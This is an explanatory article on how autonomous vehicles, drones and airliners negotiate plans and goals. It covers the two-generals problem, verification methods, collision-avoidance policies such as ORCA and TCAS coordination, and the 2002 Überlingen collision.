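# Vehicles and swarms that negotiate goals and plans: safety and verification in collision avoidance and area surveillance

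## How agreeing on a plan differs from sharing information

Autonomous vehicles such as self-driving cars, survey drones and robotic patrol boats often work close to one another, and many exchange radio messages to keep apart or divide up a job. Most of these messages are context exchange, in which a vehicle sends others its state, surroundings or intentions and requests nothing in return. Some vehicles also negotiate, exchanging proposals and replies until every party accepts a plan or a division of goals, or the attempt fails. Engineers use negotiation in collision avoidance, where vehicles must decide which one gives way, and in area surveillance, where several vehicles watch an area too large for one.

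A successful negotiation produces commitments, which are promises that another vehicle relies on when it acts. Vehicles negotiate to make this reliance possible, but it also creates most of the new dangers. Broadcast information can be out of date, but negotiation adds the risk that one vehicle treats a promise as in force when the other has no record of it.

### One crossing, four kinds of cooperation

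The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), known as J3216. SAE, a professional society that writes vehicle standards, revised it in April 2025. J3216 sorts cooperation into four classes, from A (least cooperation) to D (most), according to FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024). FAME contributes to an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, which takes its definitions of the classes from the 2021 edition of J3216. SAE wrote the classes for road vehicles, but nothing in them is specific to road vehicles, and two drones make a simpler example than two cars.

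Suppose one drone is flying east and another north, both at the same height and at 15 metres per second. Each is 300 metres from the point where their paths cross. If neither changes anything, they will collide in 20 seconds.

With status sharing (Class A), each drone broadcasts its position, speed and heading, plus anything useful its sensors have detected, such as a crane. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) summarizes this as "Here I am, and here is what I see." The northbound drone can use this information to predict a collision and slow down, but it makes that choice alone. It may rely only on the report having been accurate when it was sent, and the eastbound drone is free to turn a second later.

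With intent sharing (Class B), the eastbound drone also broadcasts the path it means to fly for the next half minute, which spares the northbound drone some guesswork. The drones still haven't agreed to anything. FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) says that receivers need not act on the plan, and that everyone must continue to operate competently whatever the others do. Sharing intentions can even leave the conflict unresolved. For example, if both drones read the other's plan and slow down by the same amount, they are still on course to collide, only later.

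Under agreement seeking (Class C), the eastbound drone asks to cross first and asks the northbound drone to hover short of the crossing until it has passed. The request therefore contains a plan for another vehicle. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) makes the same distinction, between "What I plan to do" and "What I want you to do". The northbound drone can accept or refuse, and if it accepts, the eastbound drone may rely on the hover. From here on, "negotiation" means Class C. The J3216 definition of this class allows that a vehicle may not carry out the agreed action and requires every party to cope if that happens, so a commitment is a strong reason to expect the action but not a guarantee.

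Finally, a ground controller could order the northbound drone to hover. This is prescriptive cooperation (Class D), "I will do as directed", and the receiver does not have to be willing when the order is given. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), it depends on a prior understanding that the receiver will obey, for instance between a fleet's operations centre and its own vehicles. The controller decides, and the eastbound drone relies on the northbound drone receiving and obeying the order. *CoSafe* (2026) is a road example in which a roadside unit collects each automated car's state and planned path, then sends a safe trajectory only to the cars it has flagged as unsafe.

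The border between Classes C and D is not sharp. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, gives even the prescriptive service an acceptance phase. It also has the receiving vehicle check each instruction before passing it to the software that plans manoeuvres, so an instruction closely resembles a proposal.

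SAE cautions that nothing in J3216 should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. That is a sensible default for drones too. A vehicle should still have something safe to do when it loses radio communication.

### Grades of agreement

ETSI distinguishes four kinds of agreement. In the simplest, one vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and the other explicitly accepts or rejects it.

The answer can also be indirect. The northbound drone does not reply but changes the path it already broadcasts, and the eastbound drone treats the change as consent. This saves a message, and the evidence of consent is the behaviour itself. However, the behaviour can be ambiguous, because a drone that slows down might be accepting the request or avoiding a bird.

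ETSI's other two grades allow counter-proposals. With one partner, the northbound drone might propose climbing 20 metres instead of hovering. With several partners, there are multiple rounds of proposals and counter-proposals, and ETSI expects this can find the best trajectories for everyone. It also has the most ways to fail to reach agreement, since each extra party may refuse or its reply may be lost. ETSI does not rank the grades in general. The right one may depend on the use, the number of road users and the layout of the road.

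The vehicle that needs something also does not have to open the exchange. The northbound drone could offer to hold before it receives a request. A roadside station can propose a plan to vehicles that have none. In ETSI's example, a station at a toll plaza suggests a gate to each approaching car. The cars may decline, and the joint action starts only once all the vehicles concerned have accepted.

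*Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) describes a protocol in which vehicles normally stay in an intent-sharing state and broadcast their planned paths at least once a second. When one vehicle needs help from another, the pair exchanges a request, a response and a confirmation. Both then broadcast status messages every 100 milliseconds during the manoeuvre and return to intent sharing afterwards. Every coordination message includes the identities of both vehicles, a number for the manoeuvre and its timing, so that vehicles do not confuse two agreements in progress at once. Standards in this area are new, and *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) cites ETSI's specification for the manoeuvre coordination service as a draft (version 0.0.9, January 2025).

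### Plans and goals

Every agreement discussed so far concerns a plan for who goes first, who slows down, or which of two airliners on converging courses climbs. Such an agreement lasts seconds, until the vehicles have passed each other.

Vehicles can also negotiate goals, that is, who does which job. Say that the two drones are surveying a farm and the eastbound one, low on battery, asks the other to take over the northern fields. If the other agrees, the agreement may have to hold for an hour, despite weather, breakdowns and further changes of goals. A misunderstanding about a plan can cause a collision, which is obvious when it happens, but a misunderstanding about goals will likely leave a field that neither drone is watching, and people might not notice until something happens there. Changing goals can also create new collision risks, because a drone with a new job flies a new route,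 which may cross the other drone's.

J3216 fits collision avoidance much better than area surveillance. FAME defines agreement seeking by its influence on specific driving actions, which don't include dividing up a surveillance mission. Both cases have the same underlying communication problem.

### What a lost message does

Suppose the radio link loses one message in ten, independently, and the eastbound drone sends its status ten times a second. If one message is lost, the northbound drone's information is a tenth of a second older than usual, which at 15 metres per second means an error of about 1.5 metres. The next message corrects this completely because it carries the whole current state. The probability of losing five messages in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Even then, the northbound drone can detect the half-second gap from its own clock and allow a wider margin.

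Now take the negotiated crossing, as a request, a grant and a confirmation that the grant arrived. Each message goes out once, and only if the one before it got through. The exchange can end in four ways. (What a drone "believes" is just what its software has on record.)

| Messages that arrive | Probability | Eastbound drone's record | Northbound drone's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Asked, no answer | No request |
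| Request | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Asked, no answer | Granted, no confirmation |
| Request and grant | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | Agreed | Granted, no confirmation |
| All three | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | Agreed | Agreed |

In the two middle rows, the northbound drone has the same record, but the eastbound drone has permission in only one of them. If the northbound drone treats silence as "no deal" and flies on, there is no conflict when the grant was lost. When only the confirmation was lost, it flies into a crossing that the eastbound drone, having received permission, treats as clear. The northbound drone cannot tell which message was lost. Given that it has sent a grant and heard nothing back, the chance that the eastbound drone has received permission is 0.081 / 0.171, about 47%.

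The figures 0.081 and 0.00001 are not directly comparable, because the first allows one try and the second allows five. If the drones send every negotiation message five times, the chance of losing only the confirmation also falls to about 0.00001. Repetition is therefore worthwhile, but however many copies are sent, a drone that has granted a request and heard nothing back still cannot tell whether the other drone received the grant. The calculation also assumes that losses are independent, which is optimistic because a hill between the drones would block all five copies.

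Information sharing runs into the same problem once vehicles must agree on whether to use the information. In *How to Stop Disagreeing and Start Cooperating*, Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2018) study vehicles that broadcast their position, speed and intention and must agree whether to drive cooperatively on the shared data or autonomously on their own sensors. They note that no protocol can guarantee that agreement, because wireless links fail.

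### The two generals

The reason is a result in computer science known as the coordinated-attack or two-generals problem, which Gray introduced in 1978. The standard treatment is Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have not agreed on a plan in advance, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may never arrive.

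General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A does not know this and will not attack yet, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B has the plan. But B does not know that the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A would not attack without it. B therefore needs A to acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A does not know whether that message arrived, and so on.

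One might hope that some cleverer exchange gets out of this. Halpern and Moses show by induction on the number of delivered messages that none does:

1. If no message arrives, B never hears of the attack, so a guaranteed joint attack is impossible.
2. Assume that *k* delivered messages are not enough, and suppose that some protocol succeeds with *k* + 1.
3. Whoever sends the last of those messages attacks without ever learning whether it arrived.
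4. The protocol guarantees that both attack or neither does. So the intended receiver must attack as well, even if the last message never comes.
5. Then the last message made no difference and *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

Because messages can be lost, any protocol that guarantees the generals will never attack separately also keeps them from attacking at all, even on a night when the messenger gets through every time.

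Halpern and Moses explain this through common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message adds only one layer of this knowledge. Reliable delivery does not fully solve the problem. If every message is sure to arrive, either at once or after ε seconds, but carries no time stamp, each further layer of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the group never reaches common knowledge. The problem goes away if the delay is exactly known, or if both sides can read the same clock and stamp their messages with it.

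### What the argument leaves open

The theorem rules out certainty, but Halpern and Moses point out that a protocol can still ensure that if one general attacks, the other very probably will, given suitable assumptions about how often messages get through. Those assumptions are the weakness of this approach. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the probability is often quite hard to determine in the situations the generals represent.

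Vehicles have a better solution. The generals are defeated whichever of them acts alone, but the drones are in danger only if the eastbound drone crosses while the northbound one is not holding. If the northbound drone hovers and the eastbound one stays away, they only waste some battery. The drones therefore need only a one-way guarantee that if the eastbound drone crosses, the northbound drone is holding, and a lossy link can provide that.

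The drones can avoid a collision if whichever one is uncertain waits. The northbound drone starts to hover before it sends the grant and keeps hovering until it hears or sees that the other has crossed. The eastbound drone stops short unless it has received a grant. Applied to the table, these rules keep the drones apart whichever message is lost. If the request is lost, the eastbound drone stops and the northbound one passes. If the grant is lost, both hover. If the confirmation is lost, the eastbound drone crosses while the northbound one is still hovering, so safety doesn't depend on the confirmation. Road vehicles that ask permission to cross a junction can use the same asymmetry.

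This depends on waiting being safe. A multirotor drone can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and needs another backup manoeuvre, an action it can always take safely without anyone's agreement. Two drones can also deadlock, both hovering while each waits for the other. The obvious remedy, a timer after which the northbound drone gives up and flies on, is dangerous because the grant may have arrived after all.

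Putting an expiry time in the grant works better. Suppose the grant gives the eastbound drone the crossing until 14:05:20, and the two drones' clocks never differ by more than a second. The eastbound drone enters only if it can leave by 14:05:20 on its own clock, and the northbound drone waits until 14:05:21 on its own. A missing message then causes only a bounded wait. No message format can remove the remaining risk that the eastbound drone breaks down halfway across.

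*Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (2014) describes a related design for groups of road vehicles. The vehicles exchange messages in rounds, each with a deadline. Once every vehicle has the others' data, each works out its own action locally by the same deterministic rule, so they need no further round of replies. A vehicle that had a communication failure in one round sends an agreed default value instead of its data in the next, and the others then learn of the failure if that message arrives.

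### Safety and liveness

Work on verification distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the two drones never come within ten metres of each other. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that each drone gets across. When the grant goes missing and both drones hover, the safety property holds but the liveness property fails.

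Engineers have to require both that the drones stay safe and that each one eventually crosses, because either requirement is easy to satisfy alone. Two drones that never take off are safe, and two that ignore each other will both get across unless they collide. A recording of one near miss refutes the safety claim, but no finite recording can refute the claim that a drone eventually crosses, since it might cross after the recording ends. Practical requirements therefore often set a deadline, such as 30 seconds, so that a recording can show the requirement was not met.

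### Checking that a negotiation works

Verification means determining whether a system meets its requirements. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) presents an IEEE working group's view of why autonomy makes this hard. Users tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system works out how. Its planner puts together actions on the spot, in more situations than anyone could test. Its designers never imagined some of those situations, so they could not model them. Legal and social expectations add to the difficulty because people can be asked to "behave reasonably", but that is very difficult to write as a requirement. Developers also cannot rely on counting accidents, because showing by experience that a vehicle has fewer than one accident per million hours would mean operating it unverified for a very long time.

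For a negotiating vehicle, the other vehicle's decision-making is another unknown in the environment, and a different manufacturer may well have designed it. Researchers repeatedly use four methods to try to deal with these unknowns.

Simulation runs the system many times in an artificial world. A million simulated crossings with 10% message loss would hit the missing-confirmation case about 81,000 times, so a bug there would show up quickly, but one that needs a one-in-a-billion coincidence would probably stay hidden. Simulation is useful because it can include wind, sensor noise and the real control software without risking injury in a crash.

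Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for a violation of a stated property, so it covers rare cases as well as common ones. It would check what happens when each message arrives and when each is lost, and if it found a collision, it would print the sequence of events that led there. The difficulty is that the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of drones. If each drone has ten possible states, two drones have 100 combinations and ten drones have ten billion. The result also applies only to the model, and Leahy and colleagues stress that the model must preserve the features of the real system that matter to the requirement.

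Theorem proving replaces the search with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. The five-line induction about the generals covers every possible number of messages at once, which a search cannot do, and a proof can likewise cover any number of vehicles. Such a proof usually takes skilled people a lot of work, and it applies only where its assumptions hold, for example that clocks never differ by more than a second.

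A runtime monitor is a simple component that checks the vehicle during operation and triggers a fallback when a safety condition is about to fail. It does not need to foresee the cause, which makes it attractive where the planner is too complicated to verify. But Leahy and colleagues point out that detecting a problem is easier than deciding how to respond. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but that alone does not settle whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain conditions or stop altogether. The choice is harder when another vehicle is relying on a commitment. If a monitor on the northbound drone detects that the battery will not last for the hover the drone has promised, the drone could land at once, fly on or ask the other drone to hurry. Each response affects the vehicle relying on the promise, and the designers must also verify the one they choose.

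## Avoiding collisions without negotiating

Negotiation brings its own dangers, so it matters how much safety vehicles can get without it. They can instead share only their state or their intentions, and all follow the same rules, which engineers fixed in advance. Researchers have proved that some of these rules prevent collisions among any number of vehicles, but their proofs that every vehicle also reaches its destination are much weaker.

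### Reserving room to circle

A fixed-wing aircraft can wait by flying in a circle. In *Decentralized Cooperative Conflict Resolution for Multiple Nonholonomic Vehicles*, Frazzoli, Pallottino and colleagues base a collision-avoidance policy on this backup manoeuvre. Their vehicles move in two dimensions at the same constant speed and have a minimum turning radius. Each vehicle knows the positions and headings of those nearby, but not their destinations.

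Every vehicle reserves a disc with the same centre as the tightest right-hand circle it could start flying now. The disc's radius is the turning radius plus half the required separation. For example, an aircraft that turns in a radius of 50 metres and must stay 20 metres from others reserves a disc of radius 60 metres. The aircraft is always 50 metres from the centre, 10 metres inside the edge, so two such aircraft are at least 20 metres apart if their discs do not overlap.

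A vehicle can stop its disc at any moment by turning right as tightly as possible, because it then circles a fixed point. To move the disc, it waits until it is heading the right way and then straightens out. When two discs touch, neither vehicle may move its disc towards the other. A blocked vehicle circles until it can roll its disc anticlockwise around the edge of the disc blocking it.

The discs never overlap, however many vehicles there are, because they start apart and move continuously, no permitted move pushes one disc into another, and stopping is always an option. Each vehicle has little to track, since at most six discs can touch its own and it needs information only about vehicles within four turning radii plus the separation distance (220 metres in the example). This safety proof holds only if every vehicle obeys the policy and has accurate positions.

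Liveness, meaning that every vehicle eventually arrives, is harder to prove because two vehicles might roll around each other forever. Frazzoli and colleagues prove that both arrive if the discs they would reserve at their destinations have centres more than two disc diameters apart (240 metres in the example), because the pair then cannot keep both destinations covered as they roll. They state that a similar proof works for three vehicles but do not give it, and they have no proof for more than three. In their simulations, tight clusters of 7, 19 and 37 vehicles all untangled themselves and arrived. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the worst starting arrangement because only a few were tested.

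### Splitting the correction

A multirotor drone can change its velocity quickly, so it does not need to reserve a whole turning circle. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which the roboticist Jur van den Berg and colleagues devised, works with velocities instead of discs.

Two drones, A and B, are flying almost exactly head-on. They are 200 metres apart, each moves at 10 metres per second, and they must stay at least 10 metres apart. Whether they come too close depends only on A's velocity relative to B, which is 20 metres per second. Relative velocities that would bring the drones within 10 metres of each other during a chosen look-ahead time are forbidden. On a diagram of velocities, these form a cone that opens towards B. The cone has a blunt tip because a very slow approach would take longer than the look-ahead time.

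The current relative velocity lies inside the cone, so each drone calculates *u*, the smallest change that would move that velocity to the cone's edge. The sine of the cone's half-angle is 10/200, or 0.05, so *u* is 20 × 0.05 = 1 metre per second, almost directly sideways. Each drone makes half of this change, in opposite directions. When they draw level after 10 seconds, each has moved 5 metres aside, so they pass 10 metres apart.

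More exactly, A may choose any velocity *v* for which (*v* − (*v*ₐ + *u*/2)) · *n* ≥ 0, where *v*ₐ is A's current velocity and *n* is a unit vector pointing out of the cone at the nearest point on its edge. B has the mirror-image condition. Adding the two conditions shows that the relative velocity changes by at least the length of *u* in the direction *n*. Since the forbidden set is convex, this is enough to take the relative velocity out of the set. A drone with several neighbours has one condition for each, and picks the velocity that satisfies them all and is closest to its preferred velocity.

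Each drone makes only half the correction because, if each made all of it, both would find the conflict gone, turn back towards their original courses and recreate it. The guarantee therefore depends on both drones following the rule. If B flies straight on instead, A's half gives only 5 metres of separation. A recalculates constantly and makes up half of the remaining shortfall each time, so it may well get clear if it has plenty of room, but it may not if B appears at short range or turns towards it. The guarantee can also fail in a dense crowd, where there may be no velocity that satisfies every condition, and ORCA does not guarantee that any drone will reach its destination.

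### Leaving every car able to brake

Cars take time to stop, so an action that avoids a collision now can still make one unavoidable later. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) models a road network as a grid of cells on which cars move in discrete time steps. Every car's backup manoeuvre is to brake as hard as possible in its lane until it stops. A car may take an action only if the action causes no immediate collision and leaves every car, itself included, able to carry out its backup manoeuvre safely. For instance, a car may not cut in so close that the car behind could no longer stop in time.

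The safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves:

1. At the start, every car has a safe backup manoeuvre.
2. If this is true at the beginning of a step, every car has at least one permitted action, because it can brake. The rules then make it choose a permitted action.
3. Permitted actions cause no collision and leave every car with a safe backup, so the condition is true again at the next step.
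4. By induction, no collision ever happens.

Most of the work is in step 2, because whether one car's action is safe can depend on what another car does at the same time. Cai and colleagues mainly handle this by ordering the cars. Among cars going the same way, those in front choose first and those behind respond. Traffic lights separate crossing traffic. Cars exactly side by side still choose simultaneously. If the left-hand car changes lanes into the cell that the right-hand car is entering, they crash, even though either move would be safe alone.

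The cars settle such conflicts with tokens. A car gains a token whenever it fails to make progress and loses all its tokens when it succeeds. The car that wants to change lanes sends a request, the car with more tokens wins, and ID numbers break ties. If the car that received the request loses, it must brake.

Vehicles need agreement for liveness, meaning that each car eventually makes progress, but in principle they do not need it for safety. A rule against changing lanes beside another car would prevent the crash without any messages, but a car that needed the other lane to reach its turning might wait forever. If the cars negotiate with tokens, the waiting car eventually has more than its rivals and can change lanes.

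The published protocol separates the two less cleanly. Its safety proof for side-by-side cars relies on at most one of them winning, and Cai and colleagues assume that every request and token count arrives intact. If a message were lost or garbled, both cars might conclude that they had won. The rule for the crossing drones, under which the uncertain party waits, could probably fix this. A car would then stay in its lane unless it had received explicit permission.

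Even with perfect messages, the liveness proof covers only sparse traffic. If cars fill a loop of road, each waits for the one ahead and none can move. To rule this out, Cai and colleagues require the number of cars in the whole network to be less than *M* − 1, where *M* is the number of cells, not counting intersections, in the smallest loop. If that loop has 20 cells, the network may contain at most 18 cars. They admit that this limit is conservative, and their simulations exceeded it without a deadlock or a collision. In 100 runs on each of three maps, an average of 77%, 36% and 43% of cars reached their destinations within 250 steps. New cars kept entering during the runs, so the others were not necessarily stuck. The model has no pedestrians, cyclists or sensor errors.

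### What knowing intentions adds

A vehicle that knows only another's current speed has to allow for everything the other might do next. In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues simulate a car waiting on a slip road while another approaches at 13.4 metres per second, starting 120 metres before the merge zone. The approaching car sends its status ten times a second. It also says that for the next ten seconds it intends to stay in its lane, keep within about half a metre per second of its current speed, and accelerate or brake by no more than 0.3 metres per second squared. After each status message, the waiting car calculates whether it could merge ahead without any risk of conflict. As the other car approached, the waiting car could merge safely ahead for significantly longer when it knew the other's intention than when it had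 only status messages.

This benefit persists under heavy message loss. Wang and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times at each loss rate, and the average gain barely changed as delivery fell from 100% to 40%, then dropped sharply. The gain held up because one message covers ten seconds, and at 40% delivery the chance of losing ten messages in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. However, the simulation treated losses as independent and dropped only intent messages, not status messages. In road tests on two Michigan highways, message size greatly affected delivery. A 51-byte message giving limits on speed and acceleration got through more often than messages of several hundred bytes listing future positions, especially at long distances.

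Wang and colleagues measured the opportunity to merge, not collisions. The merge is free of conflict only if the approaching car stays within its stated limits, and intent sharing does not commit it to doing so. If the waiting car pulls out and the other then speeds up, both still need some way to avoid a crash.

Shared intentions also do not settle who goes first when all the vehicles decide at once. Varga (2017), in *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour*, describes two cars meeting where parked cars leave room for only one to pass. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, they deadlock. Varga argues that the cars must not choose at random, as game theorists often let players do in this situation, because both might still choose to go.

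Most of the results Varga reviews concern congestion. A navigation service could collect the routes cars have chosen, forecast the traffic and send the forecast to cars still choosing. In some road networks, though, cars that each use this forecast selfishly can end up with longer journeys than if they had no live information, because the forecast leaves out cars deciding at the same moment. In one small network with a single stream of traffic, where cars choose one after another, there is a proven limit on how much worse off they can be. Varga conjectures that preventing simultaneous decisions would also calm traffic in larger networks. The rule that the car in front chooses first similarly puts lane-change decisions in order.

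### When messages are late or missing

*R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) extends the idea of a permanent backup to vehicles that have limited radio range and can replan at any time. A vehicle checks each new path against the current paths of all the vehicles it can reach by radio. The new path must end in a backup that the vehicle can continue forever, such as circling, and must stay within a distance *R* of the point where the vehicle planned it. If the vehicle finds no valid new path, it continues on its old one, which is already safe.

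The radio range has to be 3*R* plus the required separation. Two paths can conflict only if their starting points are within 2*R* plus the separation of each other, and the other vehicle may have moved up to *R* since it planned. With a range of 310 metres and a separation of 10 metres, a vehicle can therefore plan up to 100 metres from where it is. Vielmetti and colleagues simulated up to 128 vehicles, but their proof assumes that messages within range arrive instantly. If messages took a tenth of a second, the problem of simultaneous decisions would return, because two vehicles that replanned within the same tenth could each check a new path against the other's old one.

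Delay also degrades plans that vehicles optimise jointly, where each vehicle repeatedly adjusts its own version of the plan until all the versions match. Tajbakhsh, Saravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, show that the usual calculation treats an out-of-date plan as a real disagreement, and the resulting errors accumulate. Their method gives older data less weight, which improves the plans but does not guarantee safety.

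Real radios can be much worse than the proofs assume. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight small quadrotors outdoors. Every half second, each drone calculated and broadcast a box containing the positions it expected to be able to reach in the next four seconds. If a drone found that another's box overlapped its own, it braked and hovered. On average, the drones received only about 60% of the messages they should have, and the slowest message took nearly 2.8 seconds.

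To test the system, the researchers ordered all the drones to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. This is good evidence that the method works on cheap hardware, but not proof, because even if the trials were independent, a true failure rate of 2% would be compatible with a perfect record. Phillips and colleagues also calculate that a drone has a 99% chance of receiving at least one of five messages, since 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99, but this assumes that message losses are independent. The design is vulnerable to a long radio blackout because a drone that receives nothing from a neighbour carries on as if the way were clear.

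*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) presents a method for avoiding collisions without radio messages. Engineers give every robot the same rules in advance, much like traffic rules. The rules define a contingency trajectory for each robot, and dividing planes keep the robots apart. Schildbach claims a full guarantee against collisions between members of the swarm and illustrates it in two simulations. Radio jamming cannot break this guarantee, but the guarantee covers only robots that follow the shared rules.

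## Two aircraft agreeing which one climbs

Collision avoidance between airliners may be the smallest negotiation in regular service. Two computers have a few seconds to send one aircraft up and the other down. Large US airliners have had to carry the system that does this, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), since 1993. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. International rules call such a system an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), and ACAS X is the newer family.

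TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and the pilot disconnects the autopilot and carries out the manoeuvre by hand. The computers on the two aircraft agree which one climbs, but both crews then have to follow their advisories.

The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 metres) vertically.

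### From detection to advisory

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically, usually with the aircraft's altitude. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate how far away the aircraft is. In slides for a 2024 meeting, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives a normal range of 14 nautical miles, a limit of 30 aircraft and a processing cycle of one second.

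The system measures danger mainly in time, by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at around 8,000 feet, each at 240 knots, so that they close at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS II, each crew at this height receives a traffic advisory at 40 seconds, when the aircraft are 5.3 miles apart. This advisory only helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. The resolution advisory follows at 25 seconds, or 3.3 miles. Across all altitudes, the thresholds range from 20 to 48 seconds for traffic advisories and from 15 to 35 seconds for resolution advisories, with longer warnings at higher altitudes.

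Time alone is a poor measure when aircraft converge slowly. If A is 0.2 miles behind B and overtaking by only 20 knots, it will take 36 seconds to reach B, but a small turn could cause a collision almost at once. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, 0.55 miles for a resolution advisory at this height. It applies similar tests to altitude, so an aircraft passing far overhead does not set off an alarm.

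Suppose that in the head-on encounter A is 100 feet above B. A's computer compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts within five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of gravity and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. In 25 seconds this moves A by about 460 feet. A climb would put A 560 feet above B, and a descent would take it through B's altitude to 360 feet below. The computer chooses the climb, because TCAS avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude whenever it can get the required separation (350 feet at this height) without doing so, even if crossing would give more. It then picks the mildest sufficient advisory, which in other encounters might be just "do not descend".

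### Choosing opposite directions

B's computer makes the same comparison and would normally choose to descend, so the aircraft would pass about 1,020 feet apart. However, each computer has to estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitude data that come in steps of 25 or 100 feet, so the two calculations can give different results. If both aircraft climbed, each would gain 460 feet and they would still be only 100 feet apart.

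To prevent this, A's computer sends B a coordination message once a second for as long as the advisory lasts. The message states A's choice as a restriction on B. If A has chosen to climb, the message bars B from any upward advisory, and B's computer decides only how strong its downward advisory should be. Each computer must check for this message before it chooses a direction. Usually one aircraft classes the other as a threat slightly earlier, so it chooses first and the other takes the opposite direction. However, from version 7.0 onwards, if the first aircraft has chosen to cross the other's altitude, the second may reverse that choice under certain conditions.

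Occasionally both computers select the same direction at the same moment. Every aircraft has a unique number, its Mode S address, and the aircraft with the higher number reverses its choice. Because the numbers are fixed and different, exactly one aircraft reverses.

This is a very limited form of agreement seeking. B normally cannot refuse or make a counter-proposal, because neither aircraft has time for that. But A has no standing authority over B, since whichever aircraft detects the threat first sets the directions.

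The aircraft also act without waiting for certainty, which the coordinated-attack argument shows they could never have. If A's first message is lost, B's computer chooses a direction from the geometry, as it would if A had no TCAS, and a later message reveals any clash. Airliners cannot hover and wait as the drones can, so it makes more sense for them to act at once and correct a clash afterwards. The drawback is that one crew may start in the wrong direction and lose some seconds.

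### Strengthening and reversal

After the first advisory, each computer keeps recalculating the separation. Once the aircraft are far enough apart vertically, it weakens the advisory so that they don't stray further from their assigned altitudes than necessary. If the separation is not growing as it should, the computer can strengthen the advisory, for example from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute. Its calculations allow the pilot two and a half seconds to react to the stronger advisory.

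The original directions can become wrong during an encounter, for example if one aircraft climbs when it should have descended. Version 7.0 therefore introduced reversals between two TCAS aircraft. The aircraft with the lower address can reverse its own advisory and tell the other, which then reverses too. The geometry can trigger only one such reversal per encounter.

The limit exists because too many changes would also be dangerous. A pilot who hears "climb", then "descend", then "climb" again may well stop trusting the system. But if a reversal is too hard to trigger, one aircraft can keep following an agreement that the other has already broken.

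### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

Both aircraft were cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, controlled from Zurich. One controller there was handling all the traffic, at two workstations with separate radio frequencies, while his colleague rested. Management had tolerated this arrangement for years. Technicians were working on the equipment that night, so the visual conflict alert was unavailable and the main telephone system was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times, but could not get through.

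| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb", just as the pilot starts to descend |
| 34 | Crew starts to descend | Descent continues |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
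| 13 | Crew reports "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The computers had correctly assigned opposite directions, with the Boeing, which was about 50 feet lower, to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending.

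The guidance at the time makes that choice easier to understand. The Tupolev's operations manual described following the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, were unclear about what a pilot should do when the controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions. BFU named these incomplete and partly contradictory rules as a systemic cause, alongside the night staffing in Zurich.

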